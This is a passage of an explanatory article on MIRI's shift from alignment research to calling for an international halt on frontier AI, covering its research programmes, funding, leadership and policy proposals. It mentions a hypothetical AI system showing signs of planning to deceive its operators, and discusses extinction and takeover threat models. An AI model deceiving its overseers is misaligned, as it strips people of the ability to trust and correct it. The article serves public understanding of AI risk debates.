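# MIRI's turn from alignment research to advocating a halt, compared with the changes of course AI developers have promised

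## MIRI and its strategies before 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent most of its first two decades studying how to make very capable AI safe. Between 2020 and 2024 it stopped treating that research as its main job because its leaders had concluded that nobody was likely to finish the work in time. They began asking governments for a halt, meaning an internationally agreed, enforced and open-ended stop to the development of more capable general AI. Some companies that build such AI have written that they would also change course if making it safe proved too hard. Nobody has settled how hard it is to make such AI safe, and comparing MIRI's decision with those promises is one way to examine the question.

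The problem is called alignment. Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. People can notice and correct a weak system that misbehaves, but they may have no way to correct one that plans and writes software better than they do. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said in Exame's interview *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026) that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that the danger begins when they would no longer fail.

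Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. MIRI also uses the phrase "smarter-than-human AI". Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They rely mainly on gradient descent. A computer starts with a network of arbitrary numbers, measures how far the network's output is from what the developers want, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The developers choose the data and the measure of error, but they do not write the finished system's reasoning and mostly cannot work it out from the numbers.

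### People, size and money

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. He had left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems and taught himself computer science. *DoomsdAI*, a September 2025 profile in DT Next, credits him with more or less inventing the field of AI safety and with contributing to the rise of the companies he now opposes. Sam Altman has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer.

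Soares was a software engineer at Google before joining MIRI and wrote most of its mathematical research agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. He was executive director until 2023. He is now more pessimistic than most people in the field, and in Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than half. Malo Bourgon joined in 2012, straight after a master's degree in engineering, and for years managed daily operations as chief operating officer. He became chief executive in 2023, when Soares became president. MIRI said the change was partly meant to make their titles fit the work they already did.

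MIRI is tiny by the standards of the AI industry. According to MIRI (2025), its yearly expenses between 2019 and 2024 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, peaking in 2020, when its team was largest. In 2025 it spent about $7.1 million. The money for research came mostly from a few large donors. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and everybody else gave about $1.1 million.

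When MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, it did not know how many donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund advocacy. A fair number did. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Of the money from individuals, 155 returning donors gave 62 percent and 195 new donors gave the rest. Two large gifts followed in early 2026, $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

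### From speeding up AI to aligning it

When MIRI began in 2000, it wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, the opposite of its present aim. According to its 2024 strategy update, it assumed that greater-than-human intelligence brings greater-than-human morality with it. If that were true, making AI more capable would also make it safe, and delay would only postpone the benefits.

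Yudkowsky then looked into what he called "the Friendly AI problem", now called alignment, and decided that he had been completely wrong. A system can be very good at reaching its goals without having good goals. MIRI dates its change of focus to about 2003, though documents of the time suggest a more gradual change. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a first version of "Creating Friendly AI" already in April 2001, and records that MIRI's tax filings still gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006.

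From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI put most of its effort into building communities and fields of study that would work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) and on clear reasoning in general. The community site LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts about reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. MIRI also co-founded and ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies.

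Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, offered a rationale in hindsight for why an AI organisation would start a blog about human reasoning. Conversations about AI risk in 1998 went in circles, he wrote, and even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject said confused things, such as that one could always unplug the machine. Machine-learning scientists started to listen, he argued, only after proponents of the idea had clarified their own concepts. This is an insider's account of his own side's success, and other things also changed between 1998 and 2014, including the performance of AI. But it explains MIRI's next step, because MIRI went on to treat confusion as the obstacle.

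### Agent Foundations

The organisation sold the Summit and the Singularity name at the end of 2012, and early in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its main work from then on was Agent Foundations, mathematical research on what goal-directed reasoning is and how to make it reliable. Benja Fallenstein and Soares wrote the research agenda, which MIRI published in 2014. Its introduction, reprinted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a superintelligent system as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

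MIRI uses the name "embedded agency" for a cluster of problems that arise because an AI acting in the real world is a physical part of that world. Textbook models put an agent outside its world. A chess program, for example, has a board, a list of legal moves and a clear boundary between itself and the game. An AI in the real world has none of these. It is smaller than the world it reasons about, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. It also has to reason about itself, and its own parts may work against one another. MIRI ran workshops on the mathematics of these problems and, through its MIRIx programme, paid for groups elsewhere to hold their own.

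One example of this work is logical uncertainty, which MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists among the central problems in the area. If nobody has computed some very distant digit of pi, a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Ordinary probability theory does not permit this. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a reasoner whose probabilities fully respect logic must already give the claim that it is a 7 a probability of either 0 or 1. The theory describes a reasoner with unlimited time to think, which no real machine has.

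MIRI's answer was logical induction, which models reasoning as an imaginary market. The probability that the reasoner gives to a mathematical statement on a given day is the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. More proofs become available each day. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. It follows that the price of every provable statement approaches one dollar. And if the digits of pi look random to every fast method of predicting them, a ticket on a distant digit being 7 settles near ten cents long before anyone computes that digit, since any other stable price would give some trader a reliable profit.

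MIRI's researchers proved that such a reasoner can exist as a computer program, though one far too slow to use. Soares valued the result anyway, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sane probabilities to mathematical facts. He called this kind of progress "deconfusion" and thought it relevant to AI because real systems might also reason about mathematics in probabilities. Yudkowsky compared the situation to that of a civilisation trying to land on the Moon before it has Newton's mechanics. The obvious objection is that other people cannot easily measure deconfusion. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, nearly conceded this when she wrote that without the concept MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

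### The research begun in 2017

According to the history on MIRI's website, by 2017 its leaders had seen funding and results in AI grow, and they had become more worried that smarter-than-human systems might arrive fairly soon. Agent Foundations was slow and depended on a rare kind of mathematician. Soares wrote that good engineers could also contribute to progress in the new research directions, which gave MIRI a way to speed up its work by spending more money. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) names five new research staff and describes a summer of trials for software engineers, which led to one hire.

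The programme sought a different way of building AI. Soares's worry about gradient descent rested on a comparison with evolution. Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, but the resulting brains want other things that used to go along with that, and people now use birth control. Similarly, developers might train a system very hard towards one target and get a system that internally pursues another, which they would struggle to see because the system is opaque. He thought making current systems more robust would not help enough, since an advanced AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

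MIRI looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", where optimization means the search for whatever scores best against some goal. The new foundations were to be transparent and alignable from the start, and as broadly applicable as gradient descent, though not necessarily as fast or efficient. The researchers also tried to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent as thinking, and ran software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously tested that way. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. MIRI continued its Agent Foundations research at the same time.

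Soares acknowledged that this was a long shot, calling it "blue sky" research and writing that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. To succeed, MIRI had to find the foundations and then explain them to the developers of general AI before they built it. By 2018, deep learning, which relies on gradient descent, already dominated the field. Even with a complete theory, MIRI would have had to persuade companies that had strong commercial reasons to keep using methods that worked.

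MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced that the exploratory work would stay private, because MIRI could not tell how far it might also help people build more capable AI. In 2018 MIRI extended this policy to most of its research, keeping results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares explained the worry with two examples. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed bounds on the error, makes computation more trustworthy and does nothing to speed up AI. Probability theory looked just as harmless but became a foundation of machine learning. He could not say in advance which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble. He also reported that researchers thought more freely in private. These reasons were reasonable, but when MIRI's leaders decided in 2020 that the programme had largely failed, outsiders had little evidence beyond their word.

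At this point MIRI was further from advocacy than it had been for years. Soares wrote in 2018 that its aim was research progress, not influence or persuasion of any kind, because most people worried about advanced AI were already doing outreach and MIRI was better at research. MIRI recalled a year after December 2019 that it had still described "steady progress" on the new directions that month, though the concrete results had disappointed it.

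### Two kinds of pivot

None of these changes came from despair about alignment. MIRI took up the problem in 2003 and tried to work faster on it in 2017, and in 2018 Soares still thought it "very possible" to clear up enough of the confusion in time. The change after 2020 was a pessimistic pivot, in which an organisation changes its main activity because it has concluded that alignment will probably not be solved in time. Several frontier developers have made conditional pivots, which are written statements that an organisation would change course if certain evidence or conditions appeared. An organisation can keep to such a statement for years without changing course, as long as the condition never arises or nobody with authority declares that it has.

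Five questions make it possible to set the two side by side.

1. **What did the organisation conclude?** "Alignment is very hard" and "alignment will not be ready in time" are separate claims. A slow field with fifty years ahead of it may be fine, and the same field with five years may not.
2. **Who judged?** The conclusion of 2003 was largely one man's. In a company the judges may be executives whose business depends on the answer.
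3. **What did it stop?** In 2017 MIRI stopped very little apart from publishing by default, which is why the change looks more like an addition than a turn.
4. **What did it start?** An organisation that stops one line of work may move its people to something it thinks more useful, or simply wait and then resume.
5. **What did it cost?** Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to get criticism from outside and to raise money, and MIRI went ahead anyway. A developer that stops training a model can lose revenue and its lead over competitors. The more an organisation gives up, the better the evidence that it believes what it says about the danger.

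## What MIRI announced, and how it reorganised, from 2020 to 2024

### December 2020: one programme fails

In MIRI's December 2020 strategy update, Soares wrote that the private research begun in 2017, which he had been most excited about, had "largely failed". He meant only that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there.

Soares did not know why it had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. If MIRI hired the wrong people or managed them poorly, another group could succeed with the same idea. If the theory was wrong, that rules out only one approach. The failure would count against every group's chances only if the cause was the difficulty of the problem itself, which Soares did not claim.

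Part of his reason for stopping was that the work was going too slowly. He argued that alignment researchers work to a deadline, because somebody may build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work) before anyone knows how to align it. He concluded that they should drop a project that is too slow, even if it might eventually succeed. Some of MIRI's staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the 2017 work, for which Soares himself still had some hope.

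The 2017 programme was MIRI's largest, but others had run alongside it and continued. In 2020, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant published a framework called Cartesian frames. It treats the boundary between an agent and its world as a choice about how to divide up a physical situation, and Garrabrant used it to study agents that contain smaller agents. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for making advanced AI safe, all of which relied on roughly the machine-learning methods that developers already used. When a reader took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee replied that it was scaling back only the directions it had begun in 2017.

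MIRI's leaders were still "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other people, and the failure of their own work had not made these alternatives look any better. But every plan they floated in 2020 was for more alignment research, and none involved governments or the public. MIRI might house several approaches at once, commit to an entirely new one, or carry over what it had learned since 2017.

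### Two years of looking for another plan

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 on this search. It kept the Agent Foundations team at the same size and supported what remained of the 2017 research on a smaller scale. It also helped set up a shared office for other groups worried about extinction from AI, such as Redwood Research.

One of the new ideas was the Visible Thoughts Project. In November 2021 MIRI offered more than $1 million for a new kind of data set, which developers could use to train models to show more of their inner workings. According to its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI also hoped the prize would attract somebody who could build an organisation to do the work, because it was short of people who could run things. Neither hope came true, and MIRI closed the project in 2024. By then machine learning had changed enough that a data set that would have been useful in 2022 was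 no longer obviously worth having.

Late in 2021 MIRI published a series of long conversations setting out its leaders' views, and in 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which MIRI later recommended to people who wanted the long explanation of the danger. MIRI summarised the main points of these and similar texts as being that people would soon build smarter-than-human AI, that rushing ahead would very likely kill everyone, and that nobody knew nearly enough about how to align such systems. In MIRI's view, most of the field was either working on side issues or making assumptions that avoided the central difficulties.

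In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky was blunter about individuals, including two of the people he respected most. He said that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had foundational ideas, all of them wrong, but that something might go right with ten more people like him. He expected Chris Olah, who tries to work out what the numbers inside neural networks do, to get "far too little done far too late". Yudkowsky saw no way out through hard work alone and hoped for a "miracle", meaning any welcome surprise that showed his picture of the situation to be wrong.

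### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy in the title of a LessWrong post. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, so people working on the problem should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

He then defined dignity mathematically, as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. With base-two logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from one chance in a million to two in a million therefore adds about as much dignity as going from 1 percent to 2 percent. Somebody who thinks survival very unlikely can still use this scale to rank projects by how much they help, without pretending that any of them will probably work.

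Much of the post is about warnings that fail to stop a project. Yudkowsky imagined a researcher at DeepMind who finds signs that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, and nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't deceive them. The signs are uncertain and other companies are close behind, so the project continues. He added that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If he was right, a developer that keeps a promise to stop gains very little time unless its competitors stop too.

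Near the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" and then half takes it back, calling the post a preview of what he might need to say later. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed, a MIRI employee explained that the jokes were this reply and the title, which announced a low estimate of humanity's chances as if it were a strategy. The employee wrote that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion, and that MIRI had not adopted his attitude as a policy for its researchers or given up on reducing the risk.

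TIME (2023), in its profile of Yudkowsky, took the announcement literally. It wrote that he had "admitted defeat", that MIRI was changing its mission, and that he put humanity's chance of survival at 0 percent. As evidence that he was not joking, it reported that MIRI does not add to its employees' retirement savings. But a spokesperson had explained this by saying that AI would disrupt the future "for worse or for better", which suggests the spokesperson was not certain that everyone would die. The MIRI employee also reported a small survey from about a year before the post, in which five MIRI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Five people may not represent the whole staff, but three of them gave humanity at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

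TIME's mistake was easy to make because MIRI published no strategy update between December 2020 and January 2024, and its newsletter stopped in July 2022. For almost two years, the closest thing to a proper account of its strategy that an outsider could find had a joke as its title. The employee who explained the jokes agreed that a proper account was overdue.

### MIRI takes its case to the public

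OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both were better than some people at MIRI had expected, which made those people more pessimistic. They now found it more plausible that developers might need few or no new algorithms to build AI capable of destroying the world.

MIRI was pleasantly surprised by how receptive the public was to its arguments. Many at MIRI had long believed that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people into building it faster. Gretta Duleba, who became MIRI's communications manager in 2023, commented on that year's announcement of new leadership (MIRI, 2023) that staff were used to people in the technology industry shrugging off their arguments, and had wrongly assumed that everybody else would too. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, and according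 to TIME he was surprised by how willing the hosts were to listen.

In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on training systems stronger than GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce new models, under an international agreement that governments would enforce. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear countries to accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

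Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, according to Stewart (2024) in *April 2024 Newsletter*. It soon came up at the White House. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means ...*, describes how a Fox News reporter read out the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and several others in the room chuckled. She then said that the White House had seen the letter and already had a "comprehensive blueprint in place". She was probably thinking of the Future of Life Institute's letter, since Yudkowsky had written an article.

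The passages about force drew most of the hostile attention. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that would not stop their research. The headline fairly represents how he ranked the two dangers, but the claim about threats is wrong. He had asked governments to risk nuclear war, and he explained on Twitter that he had not meant they should use nuclear weapons first. He wanted them to state clearly in advance what they would do about a dangerous data centre, so that no other government would assume they would back down and learn otherwise too late. Duleba, who had helped to edit the draft before MIRI employed her, later said she was comfortable calling the airstrike wording a mistake. MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it and would otherwise have made the meaning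 clearer.

MIRI changed its leadership during the same months. Bourgon took the top job on a trial basis in February and officially in June, and MIRI announced the change in October. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He thought Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, because his views already carried great weight in MIRI's decisions. By then MIRI no longer had a single research programme. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund the work he favoured.

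### The Senate statement

In late 2023 US senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". Stewart writes that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking each of them for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Until shortly before then, only people who worked on AI risk had used the term.

In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement submitted on 29 November, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers would probably soon be able to build AI that surpassed people at most mental tasks. If they did so with anything like present knowledge, he wrote, people would lose control of it, and the most likely result was human extinction. He did not think that existing systems could cause this. He hoped that alignment was solvable in principle, given a large research effort that might take several generations.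 MIRI was therefore telling the Senate that alignment needs far more time than the industry is likely to allow.

Most of Bourgon's requests concerned computer chips. Training the most capable models takes a lot of expensive hardware that is hard to get and fairly easy to find, so a government that controls the hardware can control the training. He asked Congress to set up a registry of advanced chips, with their locations and owners, to pay for better enforcement of export controls, and to fund research on how to verify whether a cluster of computers is being used to develop AI. In the longer run, an international alliance would confine all such hardware to a few large clusters under common monitoring. Every member would accept the same rules, without exceptions for governments or militaries.

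In the United States, Bourgon wanted an office with the power to license the development of frontier AI. Until that existed, companies should have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's new AI Safety Institute, which would be able to stop a project if it found a national security emergency. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required companies to report the results of such tests, but Bourgon found its wording unclear on whether they had to run any, and a company that only has to report results has a reason not to test.

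He gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to what its models can do, as an example of an inadequate voluntary measure. He argued that AI companies had become so valuable that they had an almost irresistible financial reason to continue even when their systems posed severe risks.

Bourgon's statement was milder than Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Yudkowsky had asked governments to stop large training runs at once, while Bourgon asked for a coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Companies with a licence could have kept training new models in the meantime. MIRI's public demands in 2023 varied with the author and the audience, but the diagnosis was the same.

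### January 2024: three objectives

MIRI finally set out its new strategy in January 2024. In that update MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field could make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Bourgon, who wrote the update, listed three objectives:

1. **Policy.** MIRI would try to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless users.
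2. **Communications.** It would explain its view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
3. **Research.** It would continue to fund various projects, including technical alignment work as well as research that helped with policy and communications.

Bourgon expected MIRI to prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research, recorded her disagreement in a footnote. Bourgon was not very hopeful about the new priority either. He wrote that policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to work.

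If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI's second choice was an "off switch", its term for the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decided they had to. Much of what Bourgon had asked the Senate for, such as the chip registry and the research on verification, would help build that capacity even without a halt.

MIRI's verdict on the field depends as much on how soon it expects AGI as on how hard alignment is. In the fall of 2023 it polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and it reported the results in a footnote. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. A majority said less than ten years, but one person said 52, which pulled up the mean. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical researcher at MIRI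 believed, and it points to about 2032.

That verdict goes much further than what Soares said in 2020, though people often conflate the two. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes MIRI as a leader in theoretical AI safety research that "has since admitted that its efforts have utterly failed". Soares had written "largely", and he was describing one programme. MIRI continued the mathematical work it was known for. It came closest to a general admission of failure in the April 2022 post, where Yudkowsky says that MIRI did not solve alignment and at least knows it. That is a weaker claim than saying its efforts achieved nothing.

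MIRI's 2024 verdict depends on more than the failure of its own programme in 2020. It also requires that other researchers are not working on the hard part of the problem and that AGI is probably only years away. MIRI believed both, but neither follows from anything that happened inside its private research. A reader who rejects either claim can accept everything Soares wrote in 2020 and still expect the field to succeed.

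### May 2024: "Shut it Down"

Duleba wrote in a communications strategy published in May 2024 that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide, and believed that nothing less would prevent the destruction of humanity (MIRI, 2024). In January MIRI had spoken less bluntly of halting progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which leaves room for argument about which projects count. "Frontier AI systems" covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already building. Duleba also asked governments and AI companies to install the off switch in the meantime. She wrote that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI, so the ban was not meant to be permanent.

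MIRI most wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. It also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with experience in national security, and the general public, whose opinions elected politicians care about. It would keep talking to technical people partly to put itself "on trial", since only they could hold it to a high standard. Duleba did not expect to persuade a large majority of recognised AI experts, or think this was necessary. Yet Bourgon had told the Senate that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe. MIRI thus wanted expert agreement before anyone built such AI, but not before governments called a halt. This is defensible, since people commonly ask for more proof that a dangerous thing is safe than that it is dangerous, but it meant that MIRI was asking politicians to act on a view it expected many experts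 to reject.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She declined, arguing that many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She accepted that MIRI might lose invitations as a result. MIRI would also not organise protests. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones it would be too late. It did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck, and it was looking for another spokesperson.

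### When the pivot happened

MIRI's staff give different dates for the change because they are dating different events. MIRI (2024), in its end-of-year update, dates the first cuts to alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and the start of the pivot to public awareness and governance research to 2023. Howe, in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, gives early 2024, when MIRI announced the shift. For the change of activity, 2023 is the better date, since by the end of that year Yudkowsky had written for TIME, and Bourgon had taken over and given the Senate a statement. But almost all the hiring, and the end of the Agent Foundations team, came in 2024.

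After its research programme failed, MIRI went on looking for research plans for about two years before moving into politics. It turned to the public only after ChatGPT had made people willing to listen.

### New teams and the limits of charity law

At the start of 2024 MIRI's communications team consisted of Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work alone since 2014, and Duleba, who had joined full-time in September 2023. They hired Harlan Stewart in February and two writers, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe, in April. The team was small for an organisation that wanted to persuade the world's governments, and its first year went slowly.

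Howe reports that everyone at MIRI agreed on the danger and the need for a global halt, but disagreed surprisingly often about how to persuade people. Senior staff had spent years watching clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments and wanted to prevent every possible misunderstanding. The new writers had taught difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, who may struggle with technical arguments. Each side doubted that the other's drafts would persuade people. By spring Duleba had concluded that these disagreements were a major obstacle to publishing anything, and some had to wait until the team could test messages on real readers. A new website missed its launch dates in 2024. At the end of the year Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien took over some of her duties.

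MIRI's other new group worked on technical governance, research on the technical side of regulation, such as how inspectors could check that a country is keeping to an AI agreement. In April 2024 the team had two members, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and Stewart wrote that it hoped to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year. It planned to study the weaknesses of existing proposals, including companies' own scaling policies, and to look for rules that would still work as AI approached and passed human ability. By June it had sent comments to several US agencies, to the United Nations and to four senators who had drafted a framework for AI risks.

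Comments of this kind suit an organisation that cannot lobby freely. MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts it from income tax but limits its lobbying. In the discussion below MIRI's announcement, Duleba said in 2023 that this restricted how much of its budget, including salaried employees' time, could go to policy work. She therefore thought MIRI was unlikely to create a whole policy division, and it instead gave technical advice to allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy. A reader suggested founding a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which has looser lobbying rules.

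Another employee raised an obstacle besides the law, writing in the same discussion that direct talks with policymakers were far outside MIRI's expertise and might never become an important focus. Three months later, policy was MIRI's first objective. MIRI pursued it mainly through publicity and advice, and most of the people it is known to have hired in 2024 were writers.

### Money

MIRI's turn to advocacy did not raise its spending at first. Spending fell from a peak in 2020, which included the cost of moving staff out of the city during the pandemic, to $5.4 million in 2022, while its leaders were looking for a plan. MIRI projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024, less than it had expected, and $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025 as the new teams grew.

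MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024 but decided it did not need one. It had about $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, partly because most of the money was in stocks and bonds, which had risen in value. MIRI thought donors might find the new strategy easier to support, since the case for it is simpler and less technical than the case for studying the mathematics of agents. If they did not, it would have to scale back its ambitions drastically. The new strategy put MIRI's funding at risk, but by the end of 2024 it had not caused any loss visible in the accounts.

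### The end of the Agent Foundations team

In the January update, Bourgon had written that MIRI was "of course" continuing its alignment research. But in its June newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but they had become steadily more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time.

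MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal and financial structure but raise its own restricted funds. Its leaders decided against both and did not explain why. The second option would have kept the team together at less expense, so a shortage of money probably doesn't fully explain the decision.

MIRI used the phrase "parting ways", but Abram Demski wrote that August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The process that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and looking for work had taken up much of it since. Some of the mathematics continued elsewhere. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported in its mid-year update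 that work on infra-Bayesian approaches was continuing in a research stream it was splitting off.

The Agent Foundations team's departure is the clearest evidence of what MIRI stopped, which is one of the five things by which one can judge a change of course. The programme begun in 2017 had failed by its leaders' own account, so dropping it required no new opinion about alignment. Agent Foundations, however, had defined MIRI since 2013, and MIRI praised its results in the newsletter that announced the team's departure. MIRI let the team go because it no longer expected good work of this kind to matter soon enough.

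In late 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote in reply to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

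## MIRI's case for putting policy before research

MIRI moved into politics because it thought every other plan was even less likely to succeed, not because it expected politics to work. Its case therefore depends on comparing small chances of success, and someone who shares all of its pessimism about alignment could still think it chose wrongly.

Most of the argument is in three texts. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists 43 reasons to expect that the first sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* is a shorter version for general readers. The third is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call it the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The book's central claim, quoted in The Decoder, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques",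 everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that none of the problems on his list was impossible to solve in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He objects that nobody has those ideas yet and that developers will not wait for someone to find them. He also set a low bar for success, saying he would accept an AI that did one enormous and useful task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

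Soares (2026) now words the conclusion a little more mildly, calling everyone's death "the most likely outcome" in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. He told Exame that the book's title is like a remark about a bus heading for a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but sensible people stop the bus before they argue about the exact odds.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Soares puts it above 50 percent within ten years, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because his covers a fixed period and allows for the possibility that governments will act. He does not think extinction is inevitable, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026).

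### A short time limit

In *The Problem*, MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still twenty years away. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stall at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain, but engineers can sometimes make an AI ten times bigger by connecting ten times as many chips. An AI that does AI research could also help build a better successor, which would then do the research faster.

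The example of Go favors MIRI's argument, because a Go program can practice against itself without the delays that experiments often impose on scientists. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but expects a system that thinks much faster than humans to find ways to need fewer of them.

Paul Christiano, whose research ideas Yudkowsky dismissed in 2021, now also thinks very dangerous AI could be close. Christiano used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to AI agents that can do hours of a programmer's work and to Anthropic's model Mythos, whose hacking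 ability they compare to a nation state's.

### Why training does not settle a system's goals

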